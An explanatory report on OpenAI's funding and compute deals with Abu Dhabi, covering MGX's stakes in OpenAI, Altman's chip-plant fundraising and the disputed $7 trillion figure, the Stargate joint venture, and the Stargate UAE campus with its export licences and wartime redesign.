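# OpenAI and Gulf capital: MGX, Stargate and Stargate UAE

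## Abu Dhabi's AI investors and Altman's 2024 chip talks

Since 2024, OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, has looked to Abu Dhabi, the capital emirate of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), for money and computing power. MGX, a technology investment company that Abu Dhabi set up that year, has bought shares in OpenAI and promised money for a share in Stargate, a joint venture to build data centres for OpenAI in the United States. In Abu Dhabi, the AI company G42 is building a data-centre cluster that OpenAI is to operate with the software company Oracle. OpenAI also has a programme of agreements with governments, including the UAE's, on data centres and the use of its models. In 2023 and 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also asked Gulf investors to pay for a larger plan for computer chips, at first for a company to design them and then for a worldwide network of factories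 to make them.

### Compute, money and export licences

In the AI industry, "compute" means the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run AI models. Training a model involves passing enormous amounts of data through thousands of specialised processors, most of them designed by Nvidia. Running the model uses such processors again for every query. Costs therefore rise with larger models and more users, and companies must pay much of them before any revenue arrives.

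OpenAI's sales have not covered that bill. In September 2024 it was collecting more than $3 billion a year and spending about $7 billion, three people told the New York Times in a report republished by the Oman Observer as *Behind OpenAI's audacious plan to make AI flow like electricity* (2024). A year later, Fortune (2025) compared $1.4 trillion of commitments to computing infrastructure with reported revenue of $13 billion, a figure Altman called too low. Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI*, which is openly scornful of the industry's finances, gives about $50 billion of planned spending on compute for 2026 and revenue of roughly $25 billion. The 2024 and 2026 figures both put spending at about twice revenue, but the 2026 sums are several times larger. Altman defended the spending in a remark reproduced by Slashdot, saying that without the compute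 OpenAI could neither earn the revenue nor make the models.

Others have to fill the gap in the meantime, and Gulf state funds have the cash to do it. The UAE also had spare electricity, which data centre builders in the United States were struggling to find.

Besides money and power, AI projects in the Gulf need advanced chips, whose export the US government controls. A company needs a US export licence to ship them to a restricted destination. In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, for example, the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, on condition that it met security and reporting requirements. Any plan for AI data centres in Abu Dhabi therefore depends on the US government, which can cap the number of chips, attach terms or refuse a licence.

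### Who controls what in Abu Dhabi

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan is the UAE's national security adviser, deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and a brother of the country's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed. He controls G42, according to *Sam Altman says the UAE could become a 'regulatory sandbox' for AI* (Newman, 2024). G42 was founded in 2018 and sells AI and cloud computing. Its shareholders include the American investment firm Silver Lake and Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund that bought its stake in 2020, according to *Abu Dhabi Founds AI Investor MGX* (Sovereign Wealth Fund Institute, 2024).

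In January 2024 the UAE's president set up an Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, and on 11 March the council announced MGX, with Mubadala and G42 as founding partners, according to the UAE Embassy's *Abu Dhabi Launches Comprehensive Global Investment Strategy on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Tahnoon became chairman. The National (2024) reported that Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi, who ran Mubadala's direct investments, became chief executive. Tahnoon was still chairman in October 2026, when he led the board's third meeting of the year, according to Al Bayan's *طحنون بن زايد يترأس الاجتماع الثالث لمجلس إدارة «إم جي إكس»* (2026).

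He also chairs the council, as Gulf Business' *Abu Dhabi pushes deeper into AI with new investment firm* noted at the time. OpenAI therefore deals with the same man over shares, through MGX, and over a data centre, through G42, and he also oversees the emirate's AI strategy and advises the president on national security. Mubadala is also tied to both companies, as a founder of MGX and a shareholder in G42.

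Abu Dhabi conceived MGX in 2023, soon after ChatGPT's launch, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi's $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). From the start, the company expected to eventually manage more than $100 billion for itself and others, a total that was never earmarked for OpenAI. That was still the target in July 2026, according to Zawya's *Abu Dhabi's MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund*.

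That month MGX announced that its Fund I had raised $49 billion against a target of $45 billion, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target* reports that the $49 billion consists of commitments, meaning that investors promise the money and the fund draws on it as it buys. MGX described the investors as institutions and private individuals or firms from the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe, so the money it manages no longer comes from Abu Dhabi alone. By then the fund had invested in 14 companies.

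OpenAI is one of several AI companies in which MGX has invested, and some of the others compete with it directly. MGX co-led a funding round in February 2026 for Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and joined that company's $65 billion round in May. It has also invested in xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, according to Dina (2026), in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*. The Anthropic investment has been the most profitable so far. Varghese, in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, puts MGX's gain at $20 billion after Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq. Because MGX also backs OpenAI's competitors, its stake in OpenAI is poor evidence that Abu Dhabi favours OpenAI over them.

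### The chip venture, 2023 to February 2024

Altman was already seeking Gulf money for chips before MGX existed. He made a fundraising trip to the Middle East in October 2023, according to Silicon UK, which cited the New York Times. *Sam Altman was fundraising in the Middle East* (2023), a Bloomberg report published by Fortune, describes the project, code-named Tigris, as a new company that would design AI processors to compete with Nvidia's and lower OpenAI's running costs. Altman talked to Mubadala, Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund and the Japanese investor SoftBank. He wanted tens of billions of dollars for the chip company and a separate consumer device he was developing with the designer Jony Ive. These accounts rely on unnamed sources, and Mubadala, SoftBank and OpenAI declined to comment. The chip company did not yet exist when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman that November, and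 his side ventures had added to the strain between him and the board. He resumed the project when he got his job back.

OpenAI's first public agreement with an Abu Dhabi company, also from October 2023, was much smaller. G42 announced that it would build products on OpenAI's models for banks, energy companies, hospitals and public services in the region. It would also prioritise its own infrastructure for running those models locally, on Microsoft's Azure data centres. The announcement mentions no investment in OpenAI and no chip plants.

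OpenAI and G42 were also privately discussing a much larger deal. Talks with G42 alone had centred on $8 billion to $10 billion for the chip venture, according to Ludlow, Bass and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman is fundraising for a network of AI chips*. They also found that Altman's aim had changed and he now wanted factories. This was an odd choice for a software company. Amazon, Google and Microsoft design their own chips but pay specialists to make them, because a single advanced plant can cost tens of billions of dollars. Altman feared that there would be too few chips by the end of the decade, whoever designed them. The same month, the Financial Times, in a text that OODA Loop carries, reported that the talks included Tahnoon himself as one of the investors and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chip maker, as a possible partner.

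In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was in talks with investors including the UAE government about a project that would cost several trillion dollars. OODA Loop quotes the Journal as saying the project "could require raising as much as $5 trillion to $7 trillion", a range the Journal attributed to one unnamed person. Altman had met Tahnoon, SoftBank's chief executive Masayoshi Son and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, among others, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman aims to build trillion-dollar AI chip infrastructure*.

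Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman seeks $5 to $7 trillion* describes a scheme in which investors, chip makers and power companies would together have paid for new plants, perhaps partly with borrowed money. Existing manufacturers such as TSMC would have run the plants, and other companies would have run the power stations. OpenAI would have committed to being a large customer. A half-idle chip plant can ruin its owner, and a guaranteed buyer reduces that risk, but the manufacturers and investors would still have had to trust that OpenAI could pay.

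### Whether Altman asked for $7 trillion

Altman has twice publicly denied the $7 trillion figure. On stage at an Intel event, he pointed out that it came from an anonymous source and added, as quoted by Fierce Electronics, "You can always find some anonymous source to say something, I guess". In March 2024, he said in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, "I never said, like, 'We're raising $7 trillion'". He explained that he had joked online about making it $8 trillion in response to misinformation.

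The denial is narrower than it sounds. A week after the Journal's story, Stephanie Palazzolo reported in The Information that Altman had privately used the figure, but as the total that all participants would have to invest over a period of years, in everything from land and power for data centres to chip manufacturing. The New York Times later reported, citing two people briefed on a meeting at TSMC's headquarters, that Altman told executives there it would take $7 trillion and many years to build 36 chip plants and additional data centres. The arithmetic supports Palazzolo's account. At $43 billion each, the top price the Times gives for a plant, 36 plants would cost about $1.5 trillion, so most of the $7 trillion would go to other things. Altman probably did talk about $7 trillion, but it seems unlikely that he ever asked Abu Dhabi or anyone else to provide the whole sum.

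Critics mostly took the $7 trillion figure as a request. Daniel (2024), in *Sam Altman's $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics*, calculated that it was 13 times the world's 2023 chip sales of $527 billion. The comparison is a little unfair, since it sets many years of investment, much of it in buildings and power, against one year of sales. But even spread over a decade, the plan would have cost $700 billion a year, more than the whole chip industry took in during 2023. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, objected at a summit in Dubai that the world will need fewer chips than a simple projection suggests because chips keep getting faster, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says Tech Advances Will Keep AI Cost in Check*. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus doubted that so large a bet on one technology would serve anyone but OpenAI. Altman replied on X that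 people could "grind to help secure our collective future" or write Substacks about why it would fail.

Altman told Fridman that demand for phone chips is limited because most people want only one phone, while demand for compute, like demand for energy, depends on price. If compute is cheap, he argued, people will have an AI read their email all day, but if it is expensive, they will save it for curing cancer.

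On 13 February 2024, days after the Journal's story, Altman told the UAE's AI minister by video link that the country could be the world's "regulatory sandbox", a contained place for trying out AI systems and learning which rules make sense. He suggested it could then lead the discussion of global rules. Newman reports no bargain that tied the remark to the chip money, but Altman was flattering a government while seeking money from its investors.

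### How the plan shrank

The chip makers did not believe the demand forecast. TSMC's executives called Altman a "podcasting bro", one person told the Times, and thought even a few extra plants very risky. C.C. Wei, who became TSMC's chairman in June 2024, was nearly as blunt on the record, calling Altman "too aggressive for me to believe", as quoted in the headline of Tom's Hardware's *New TSMC chairman CC Wei brands OpenAI's Sam Altman 'too aggressive'* (2024). The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's chip plans were 'too aggressive' for TSMC* explains that a plant has to run at 80 per cent of capacity or more, and TSMC's projections did not show enough orders to keep some three dozen new ones that busy. OpenAI alone later made commitments of $1.4 trillion, a fifth of the reported $7 trillion, which suggests that Altman had the better sense of how much compute AI companies would try to buy.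 It does not show that they can pay for it, and TSMC would have borne that risk if it had built the plants.

Altman originally planned for the UAE to pay for chip plants, and he and his colleagues also discussed putting data centres there. US officials worried about foreign control of the chip supply and about giving Abu Dhabi too much power in the AI market. Some in the White House and Congress also feared that infrastructure in the UAE would give China a back door to the technology. In January 2024 the chairman of the House committee on China had already asked Raimondo to consider sanctions on G42 over its Chinese links. Altman countered that if the United States would not work with the UAE, China would.

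During 2024 OpenAI looked for sites and power elsewhere. In Tokyo its executives asked for 5 gigawatts (GW) of electricity, and a Japanese official laughed. In Germany they explored drawing 7 GW from wind turbines in the North Sea. Nine people close to the discussions told the Times that by September Altman had reduced his ambition from trillions to hundreds of billions of dollars, and that OpenAI had decided to win over the US government by building in the United States first. Liz Bourgeois, an OpenAI spokeswoman, denied that the company had ever considered multitrillion-dollar projects, but said the world's AI infrastructure as a whole could cost trillions over several decades.

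That month Altman took a paper called "Infrastructure Is Destiny" to a meeting at the White House. His plans had shifted from chip plants to data centres and the electricity to run them. The paper proposed building data centres in the United States. Each would cost $100 billion, hold 2 million AI chips and need 5 GW of power, which Fortune (2024) compared to the output of about five nuclear reactors. The head of the power company Constellation Energy had heard that Altman wanted five to seven of them. That would cost $500 billion to $700 billion, which fits the "hundreds of billions" in the Times report.

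OpenAI had talked with MGX about financing the infrastructure, and discussions with the UAE and the US Commerce Department were still going on in late September, when President Joe Biden and Sheikh Mohamed met in Washington and told their officials to draft a memorandum on AI cooperation. By then MGX was also considering investing in OpenAI itself, as one of several possible buyers in a $6.5 billion share sale that would value the company at $150 billion.

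## What MGX has put into OpenAI and Stargate

MGX bought shares in the sale, which closed in October 2024 at $6.6 billion, slightly more than planned, and valued OpenAI at $157 billion. It has bought more OpenAI shares in at least three deals since then. Neither company has published what MGX paid in any of these later deals, but the total size of each is public, and in two cases so are the largest investors' contributions. These figures set an upper limit on what MGX can have paid.

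| Deal | Total from all buyers | Valuation of OpenAI | MGX's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding round, October 2024 | $6.6 billion | $157 billion | Took part, amount undisclosed |
| Funding round, 2025 | Up to $40 billion | $300 billion | Took part, amount undisclosed |
| Secondary sale, October 2025 | $6.6 billion | $500 billion | One of five named buyers, amount undisclosed |
| Funding round, March 2026 | $122 billion committed | $852 billion | One of six co-leads, amount undisclosed |
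| Funding round, autumn 2026 | $15 billion by 12 November | $1.25 trillion | In talks in October, buyers not named |

Two unrelated OpenAI deals each totalled $6.6 billion, but neither total was MGX's own investment. Some outlets have confused a deal's total with MGX's investment. Entarabi's *UAE’s MGX Invests $6.6 Billion in OpenAI*, for instance, treats the whole October 2025 sale as MGX's investment.

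### The purchases up to March 2026

After the October 2024 round closed, EnterpriseAM reported that some of the money had come through special purpose vehicles, which pool money from several investors to buy one block of shares. Those investors own part of the vehicle and usually have no direct vote in the company. Whether MGX used one is not public.

Reuters reported in 2024 that OpenAI had asked that year's investors not to fund five competitors, including Anthropic and xAI, though the request had no legal force. Altman later said under oath, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that there was no general ban, but that investors with continuing access to confidential information would lose that access if they made more than passive investments in competitors. MGX later backed both Anthropic and xAI. Semafor reported that MGX's investment chief sees no conflict because OpenAI is strongest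 with consumers, Anthropic with businesses and xAI in robotics. OpenAI seems not to have minded much, since it accepted MGX as a co-lead of its own round a month after MGX had co-led one for Anthropic.

The 2025 round was far larger, but SoftBank was to provide most of the money. OpenAI planned to raise up to $40 billion in two stages, with SoftBank supplying $7.5 billion of the first $10 billion and $22.5 billion of the rest, according to Fortune (2025). That left about $10 billion for other investors, including Microsoft and the investment firms Coatue, Altimeter and Thrive. In August the investment firm Dragoneer led an $8.3 billion instalment, Smith (2025) reported. MGX's part became public only on 28 September, according to Khan's *Sheikh Tahnoon chairs MGX board meeting and reviews OpenAI and Altera deals*. The Abu Dhabi Media Office called it "an additional major investment" but gave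 no amount.

Days later MGX bought more OpenAI shares, this time in a $6.6 billion secondary sale by employees and early investors. The sellers kept the proceeds, so none of the money helped OpenAI pay for compute. The other named buyers were Thrive, SoftBank, Dragoneer and T. Rowe Price, according to Wamda's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX joins $6.6 billion OpenAI share sale*. OpenAI had authorised sales of up to $10.3 billion, and holders sold about two-thirds of that, according to Inc. Arabia's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX Joins US$6.6 Billion Share Sale Of OpenAI*.

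In January 2026 Altman was back in the Gulf, meeting some of Abu Dhabi's leading state-backed funds about a round of $50 billion or more, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Meets Mideast Investors for $50 Billion Round* (2026). But three technology companies supplied most of the money. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), published on 27 February, announced $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. MGX joined afterwards as one of five firms that would co-lead a further part of the round, worth about $10 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026).

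On 31 March OpenAI (2026) announced that the round had closed with $122 billion of committed capital, and named MGX as a co-lead along with SoftBank, Andreessen Horowitz, D. E. Shaw Ventures, TPG and T. Rowe Price. MGX's role must have been smaller than that title suggests, because a lead investor normally negotiates the price for the others, and this price had been set a month earlier. The $852 billion valuation at closing was exactly the earlier $730 billion plus the $122 billion raised. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank accounted for $110 billion of the round, and individuals investing through their banks for more than $3 billion. That leaves less than $9 billion for MGX and 24 other named institutions, so MGX probably put in a few billion dollars at most.

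OpenAI also had not received the full $122 billion. Amazon has to pay $35 billion of its share only if OpenAI goes public or reaches a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026).

The list of MGX's purchases is probably incomplete. Sharjah 24's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s second board meeting of 2026* (2026), which carries a May 2026 text from the UAE's state news agency, describes the March investment as MGX's "fifth follow-on in OpenAI". A first purchase and five follow-ons make six, but only four are public. MGX may, though, have counted instalments of the 2025 round separately.

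There is one estimate of MGX's whole stake. *Leaked Cap Table* (2026), an anonymous web page about OpenAI's ownership as of April 2026, gives MGX 0.69 per cent of the company for about $1.5 billion invested. At the March valuation of $852 billion, that stake would be worth $5.9 billion. Despite the title, the table behind such figures may not be a leak, as it appears to be a reconstruction from public filings and share-trading data, according to MEXC's *OpenAI’s Cap Table Is Out*. The entry for Amazon also suggests a reconstruction. Its 5.88 per cent is almost exactly $50 billion divided by $852 billion, but that $50 billion includes $35 billion that Amazon has not yet paid and may never owe. The estimate for MGX is plausible in size but should not be treated as a record of what it owns.

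### The autumn 2026 round

OpenAI filed a confidential prospectus for a stock-market listing in June 2026. By September, Altman thought it "ill-advised" to go public that year, and the company began looking for private money in the meantime. UAE investors apparently made the first approach, according to Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI closing on $30B 'bridge' funding round*, which relays a CNBC report. Investors had offered a valuation of $1.2 trillion, but OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*.

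In early October, OpenAI was seeking $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion before the new money. *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that MGX was discussing a group of UAE funds that might together invest up to $10 billion. The asset manager BlackRock, the University of California's endowment, Thrive and Andreessen Horowitz were also in talks. OpenAI had no lead investor and presented the valuation as fixed.

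The price stayed fixed for about three weeks. During that time, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at $50 billion a year, much less than the market had believed, and AI shares fell. Both probably weakened OpenAI's bargaining position. On 22 October CNBC reported a valuation of $1.25 trillion, much closer to the investors' opening offer than to OpenAI's, with the UAE investors now leading and Coatue expected to join.

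The expected investment also shrank. On 25 October the UAE investors and Coatue were still expected to provide up to $30 billion, according to Dina's *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (2026). On 6 November investors wired $11 billion of a possible $20 billion, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026). Bloomberg's sources for that story did not name the investors. By 12 November the total had reached $15 billion, according to a CNBC report relayed in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026).

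UAE funds were to lead the round, so some of the $15 billion probably came from them. But neither OpenAI nor MGX has confirmed that MGX paid, and the $10 billion is still only a figure the funds discussed. OpenAI had not announced a final close by early December, so up to $5 billion of the $20 billion may still be outstanding.

### Ownership, funding and shareholder rights

Suppose the UAE funds had paid the full $10 billion. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, it would have bought them 0.8 per cent of OpenAI:

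$10 billion ÷ $1,250 billion = 0.008

The same $10 billion would have been a third of the $30 billion OpenAI first sought, or half of a $20 billion round, but only 8 per cent of the money committed in March. A 0.8 per cent stake carries very little voting power, but an investor providing a third or half of a round can ask for a lower price or delay the deal, and if it withdraws, OpenAI has to replace the money quickly. This bargaining power is greatest before the investor pays. Afterwards it mostly depends on whether OpenAI expects to ask for more money. OpenAI may well do so, since it has more than $665 billion of chip and data-centre commitments, according to a figure Deutscher cites from The Information.

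MGX has no publicly known board seat, special voting power or right to confidential information at OpenAI. In 2025 it described itself to CNBC as a "core partner", a term with no legal meaning. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept about 26 per cent of the company and the power to appoint and remove its directors, while Microsoft held about 27 per cent. MGX's stake appears too small to outvote them.

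Access to confidential information is harder to rule out. Large investors in private companies often negotiate for regular financial reports, and Altman's statement under oath implies that some of OpenAI's investors do see confidential material. Listing OpenAI on the stock market might not settle the matter, because US rules require a prospectus to name only shareholders with more than 5 per cent, and all estimates of MGX's stake are well below that.

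### The Stargate joint venture

President Donald Trump announced the Stargate joint venture at the White House on 21 January 2025, with OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX as its first shareholders. It planned to spend $100 billion almost immediately and $500 billion over four years to build 10 GW of capacity.

The four partners were to put in only part of the $100 billion. Altman told colleagues the next day that OpenAI and SoftBank would each commit $19 billion and that OpenAI would hold about 40 per cent of the venture, The Information reported. His remarks implied the same share for SoftBank. *The Stargate Project*, an unofficial dataset from Data Center Observer, lists $7 billion each for Oracle and MGX. These commitments total $52 billion, and the other $48 billion was to come from lenders and further investors.

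These figures are not quite consistent. If $19 billion buys 40 per cent, all the shares cost $47.5 billion, and the 20 per cent left for Oracle and MGX would cost $9.5 billion in total, not $14 billion. Perhaps the percentages were rough, or the two smaller partners were to pay a higher price per share. Either way, the $7 billion is a reported intention, and rather uncertain.

Thirteen months later, in February 2026, The Information reported that the venture had no staff and was developing no data centres, and that people in the industry, even inside OpenAI, joked that Stargate was less a master plan than a "vibe". OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had argued over who was responsible for what, according to The Decoder's summary of the investigation, *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*. OpenAI then tried to build its own data centres, but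 lenders would not finance billion-dollar projects for a company with heavy losses and an unproven business, so it went back to the same partners one at a time.

OpenAI agreed with Oracle on 4.5 GW of capacity at several American sites, and the two companies share any cost overruns and savings. It reached a compromise with SoftBank over a 1 GW campus in Milam County, Texas. SoftBank's energy company will own the site, and OpenAI will sign a long lease and control the design. All three companies declined to comment on the investigation.

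OpenAI calls these projects Stargate too, so construction at a "Stargate site" doesn't show whether the joint venture has spent any money. Data Center Observer, for example, labels seven American sites as joint-venture projects, including an operating campus in Abilene, Texas. The Information's findings suggest the joint venture was developing none of them.

### MGX's money in Stargate sites

MGX most likely never paid its $7 billion into the venture, at least not in full. No public evidence shows a payment, and MGX has not claimed one when describing its work on Stargate. The venture had no employees or projects, so it would have had little use for the money. Aletihad's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s year-end board meeting for 2025* (2025) summarizes the board's December 2025 review of the year's infrastructure investments. The only American investment it lists with a link to Stargate is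 a stake in another company, Vantage Data Centers.

Vantage develops data centres and leases them to technology companies. MGX made "further investments" in it to support 2.3 GW of Stargate capacity in Texas and Wisconsin, according to Aletihad. The Texas campus, Frontier, is in Shackelford County, and the Wisconsin one, Lighthouse, is in Port Washington. Data Center Observer lists both as under construction. Vantage is investing more than $40 billion in the two, according to DigitalBridge, an investment firm that backs Vantage. MGX has not disclosed how much of that it contributed, and developers usually borrow much of the cost of such projects.

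MGX and BlackRock's Global Infrastructure Partners were among the buyers of Aligned Data Centers in a separate deal worth roughly $40 billion. Aletihad's summary does not link that purchase to Stargate. MGX supports Stargate UAE through Khazna, an Emirati data-centre company.

MGX would have been a minor partner in the joint venture, a company that existed to serve OpenAI. Vantage, which MGX partly owns, has other customers and earns its money from leases, but the Stargate campuses still depend on OpenAI's demand for compute and ability to pay for it. MGX's $49 billion Fund I holds both OpenAI and Vantage's North American business, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. If OpenAI could not pay for its data centres, the fund and the outside investors who joined it in 2026 could lose money on both.

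## Stargate UAE and OpenAI for Countries

On 15 May 2025, during Trump's visit to the Gulf, he and Sheikh Mohamed unveiled the UAE–US AI Campus, a plan for 5 GW of data centres on 10 square miles in Abu Dhabi. A week later OpenAI announced its part in Stargate UAE, the first 1 GW of the campus.

### The agreement of May 2025

G42 builds the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it, EnterpriseAM reported at the time. SoftBank is also a partner, though its contribution is unclear. *OpenAI*, an entry in Baxtel's trade directory, lists Nvidia as the supplier of chips, Cisco as the supplier of networking and security, and G42's cloud business as the landlord. G42 probably owns the chips as well, according to *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, a profile by Epoch AI, which tracks data centres through satellite images and company disclosures. If so, OpenAI is closer to a tenant than an owner, and G42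 carries most of the cost until its customers start paying.

Reuters puts that cost at $30 billion in *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), published by The Straits Times. Epoch AI estimates $37.9 billion, including $7.6 billion for the first 200 MW.

The two governments want the campus to serve far more people than live in the UAE. Nearly half the world's population lives within 2,000 miles of it, close enough for American cloud companies to serve without much delay, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Nuclear, solar and gas plants are to power the campus. At full capacity it could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). At that ratio, Stargate UAE would need about 5 per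 cent of current demand and its first 200 MW about 1 per cent.

The agreement also includes a UAE investment in Stargate infrastructure in the United States. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* calls this and the Abu Dhabi cluster "dual investments" but gives no amount for the US investment. The $1.4 trillion it mentions is a general UAE pledge to invest in the United States and is separate from OpenAI's own $1.4 trillion of computing commitments. MGX's investment in Vantage is the clearest public sign that Abu Dhabi is making the US investment.

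### Chips in return for cutting ties with China

The UAE got access to Nvidia's chips and other American technology. In return it agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres, according to Reuters.

A Chinese company could get access to chips in the UAE by buying them from smugglers or by renting time on them over the internet. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced measures against both. The UAE promised to prevent the diversion of chips, and the two governments agreed to strengthen "know-your-customer" checks, in which a data centre verifies who is renting its machines. Only American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers may use the campus's computing power. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* calls the framework a new global benchmark for security, but the rules had yet to be tested on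 a working campus.

None of this released any chips, since G42 still needed export licences. The clearest public record of a licence is the approval for 35,000 chips on 19 November 2025, six months after the agreement, reported by Pietsch (2025) in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*. It covers GB300s, Nvidia's most advanced chip at the time, or their equivalent, and the Saudi company Humain received the same allowance. Commerce Department officials were still discussing the conditions with the two companies when they announced the approval. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), a memo from the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, treats the sale as a core part of the Trump administration's "Compute Diplomacy".

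The licence probably does not cover even the first 200 MW. OpenAI planned to put 100,000 Nvidia processors into a 230 MW site in Norway, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway*. At that density, G42's allowance would fill about 80 MW:

35,000 ÷ 100,000 × 230 MW ≈ 80 MW

Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module that holds two processors. If the licence counts modules, it covers about 160 MW, which is still too little for the first 200 MW. The full 1 GW cluster would need about 430,000 processors. Epoch AI refers to reported export agreements that would let G42 or Oracle buy 100,000 chips a year, enough for the first 200 MW, but no single licence of that size appears to be public. G42 will need further licences as the site grows, so the US government keeps a good deal of control over the pace.

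### Whether the first 200 megawatts are running

The first 200 MW make up 20 per cent of Stargate UAE and 4 per cent of the campus. In May 2025 OpenAI expected them to go live in 2026, without saying when in the year. The official date has not slipped since. In June 2026 TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) gave it as "before the end of this year", and on 26 October EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still gave 2026. Data Center Map, a trade directory, gave the third quarter, which had ended by 26 October.

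No public evidence shows that the cluster was running by early December. Epoch AI's profile of the cluster, updated on 23 November 2026, lists its current power as zero. The profile also lists two buildings as operational on 1 December, but that entry is a projection. The profile's newest satellite image, from 16 November 2025, shows both buildings partly finished.

Epoch AI based its December estimate on a comparison with a similar data centre in Ajman, another emirate, which was running more than a year late and was due in December 2026. A year earlier, the Abu Dhabi buildings had looked three to six months behind Ajman's, but work on them was moving faster. The estimate is a reasonable guess from old pictures, and it cannot rule out a further delay or an unannounced start in late November.

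The other 800 MW are much less certain. Epoch AI's median estimate for the full gigawatt is January 2028. Its more optimistic scenario, the third quarter of 2027, depended on builders starting eight more 100 MW buildings at once in December 2025 and finishing each in about 18 months. In November 2025, the satellite image showed no clear sign of work on any of them.

### The Iran war and the redesign

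The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, Reuters reported. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video warning that Stargate UAE was a potential target. The video included a map that purported to show the site, with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight".

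Two people confirmed the location to Reuters. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran targeted during the war. None of these accounts describes a strike on Stargate UAE itself. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026) reported that state-backed companies kept building the campus through the war, after taking measures to protect their workers at the height of the conflict.

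On 11 September Reuters reported, citing six unnamed people, that the UAE was revising its plan for the campus. Four of them said the 5 GW would now probably be spread across a network of data centres around the country. Officials were considering putting some of the centres underground, and those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains in the north and north-east. The redesign also includes equipment to intercept and jam drones and missiles, and probably blast-resistant concrete and spare power and cooling systems. Daniel Benaim, a former American diplomat responsible for the Arabian Peninsula, called such changes "vitally necessary" for a region that had long marketed itself as a safe haven.

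G42 replied that work on the campus was "progressing as planned" and that it continuously reviews the project's details for security and resilience. OpenAI reported "good progress". Both replies are compatible with Reuters' account that the first phase will go ahead with some added protection and only the rest of the project will move elsewhere. Reuters uses "first phase" to mean all of Stargate UAE. If its sources meant the same, OpenAI's cluster will stay beside the air base, at a site Iran has already singled out, and the dispersal will affect only the other 4 GW.

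Reuters could not establish how close officials were to a final plan, or how the changes would affect costs and dates. The headline *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) is therefore too definite, though Stan notes in the article that the plan is unconfirmed. Splitting up the campus would be a bigger problem for training models than for answering users' queries, because training works best when thousands of chips are close together and constantly exchanging data. The campus's stated purpose is mostly to serve users in the region, which it could probably still do from several sites. But each site would need its own power, cooling and defences.

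### What OpenAI offers other governments

Stargate UAE was the first project in OpenAI for Countries, a programme that OpenAI (2025) had introduced about two weeks earlier, on 7 May 2025. A government that joins gets help building data centres on its own soil, which can keep its citizens' data in the country. It also gets a version of ChatGPT adapted to local needs and a start-up fund financed by OpenAI and local investors. In return, it helps pay for the infrastructure and invests in Stargate. An accompanying OpenAI paper on security specifies that the programme includes commitments to expand Stargate in the United States.

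The US government can block any of these projects through its export controls. OpenAI promised to work closely with the government when deciding where to deploy its technology, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told Axios that the world would have to choose between "democratic AI" and autocratic AI. OpenAI's definition of democratic AI includes preventing governments from using AI "to amass control", but the first partner in OpenAI for Countries, the UAE, is a hereditary monarchy.

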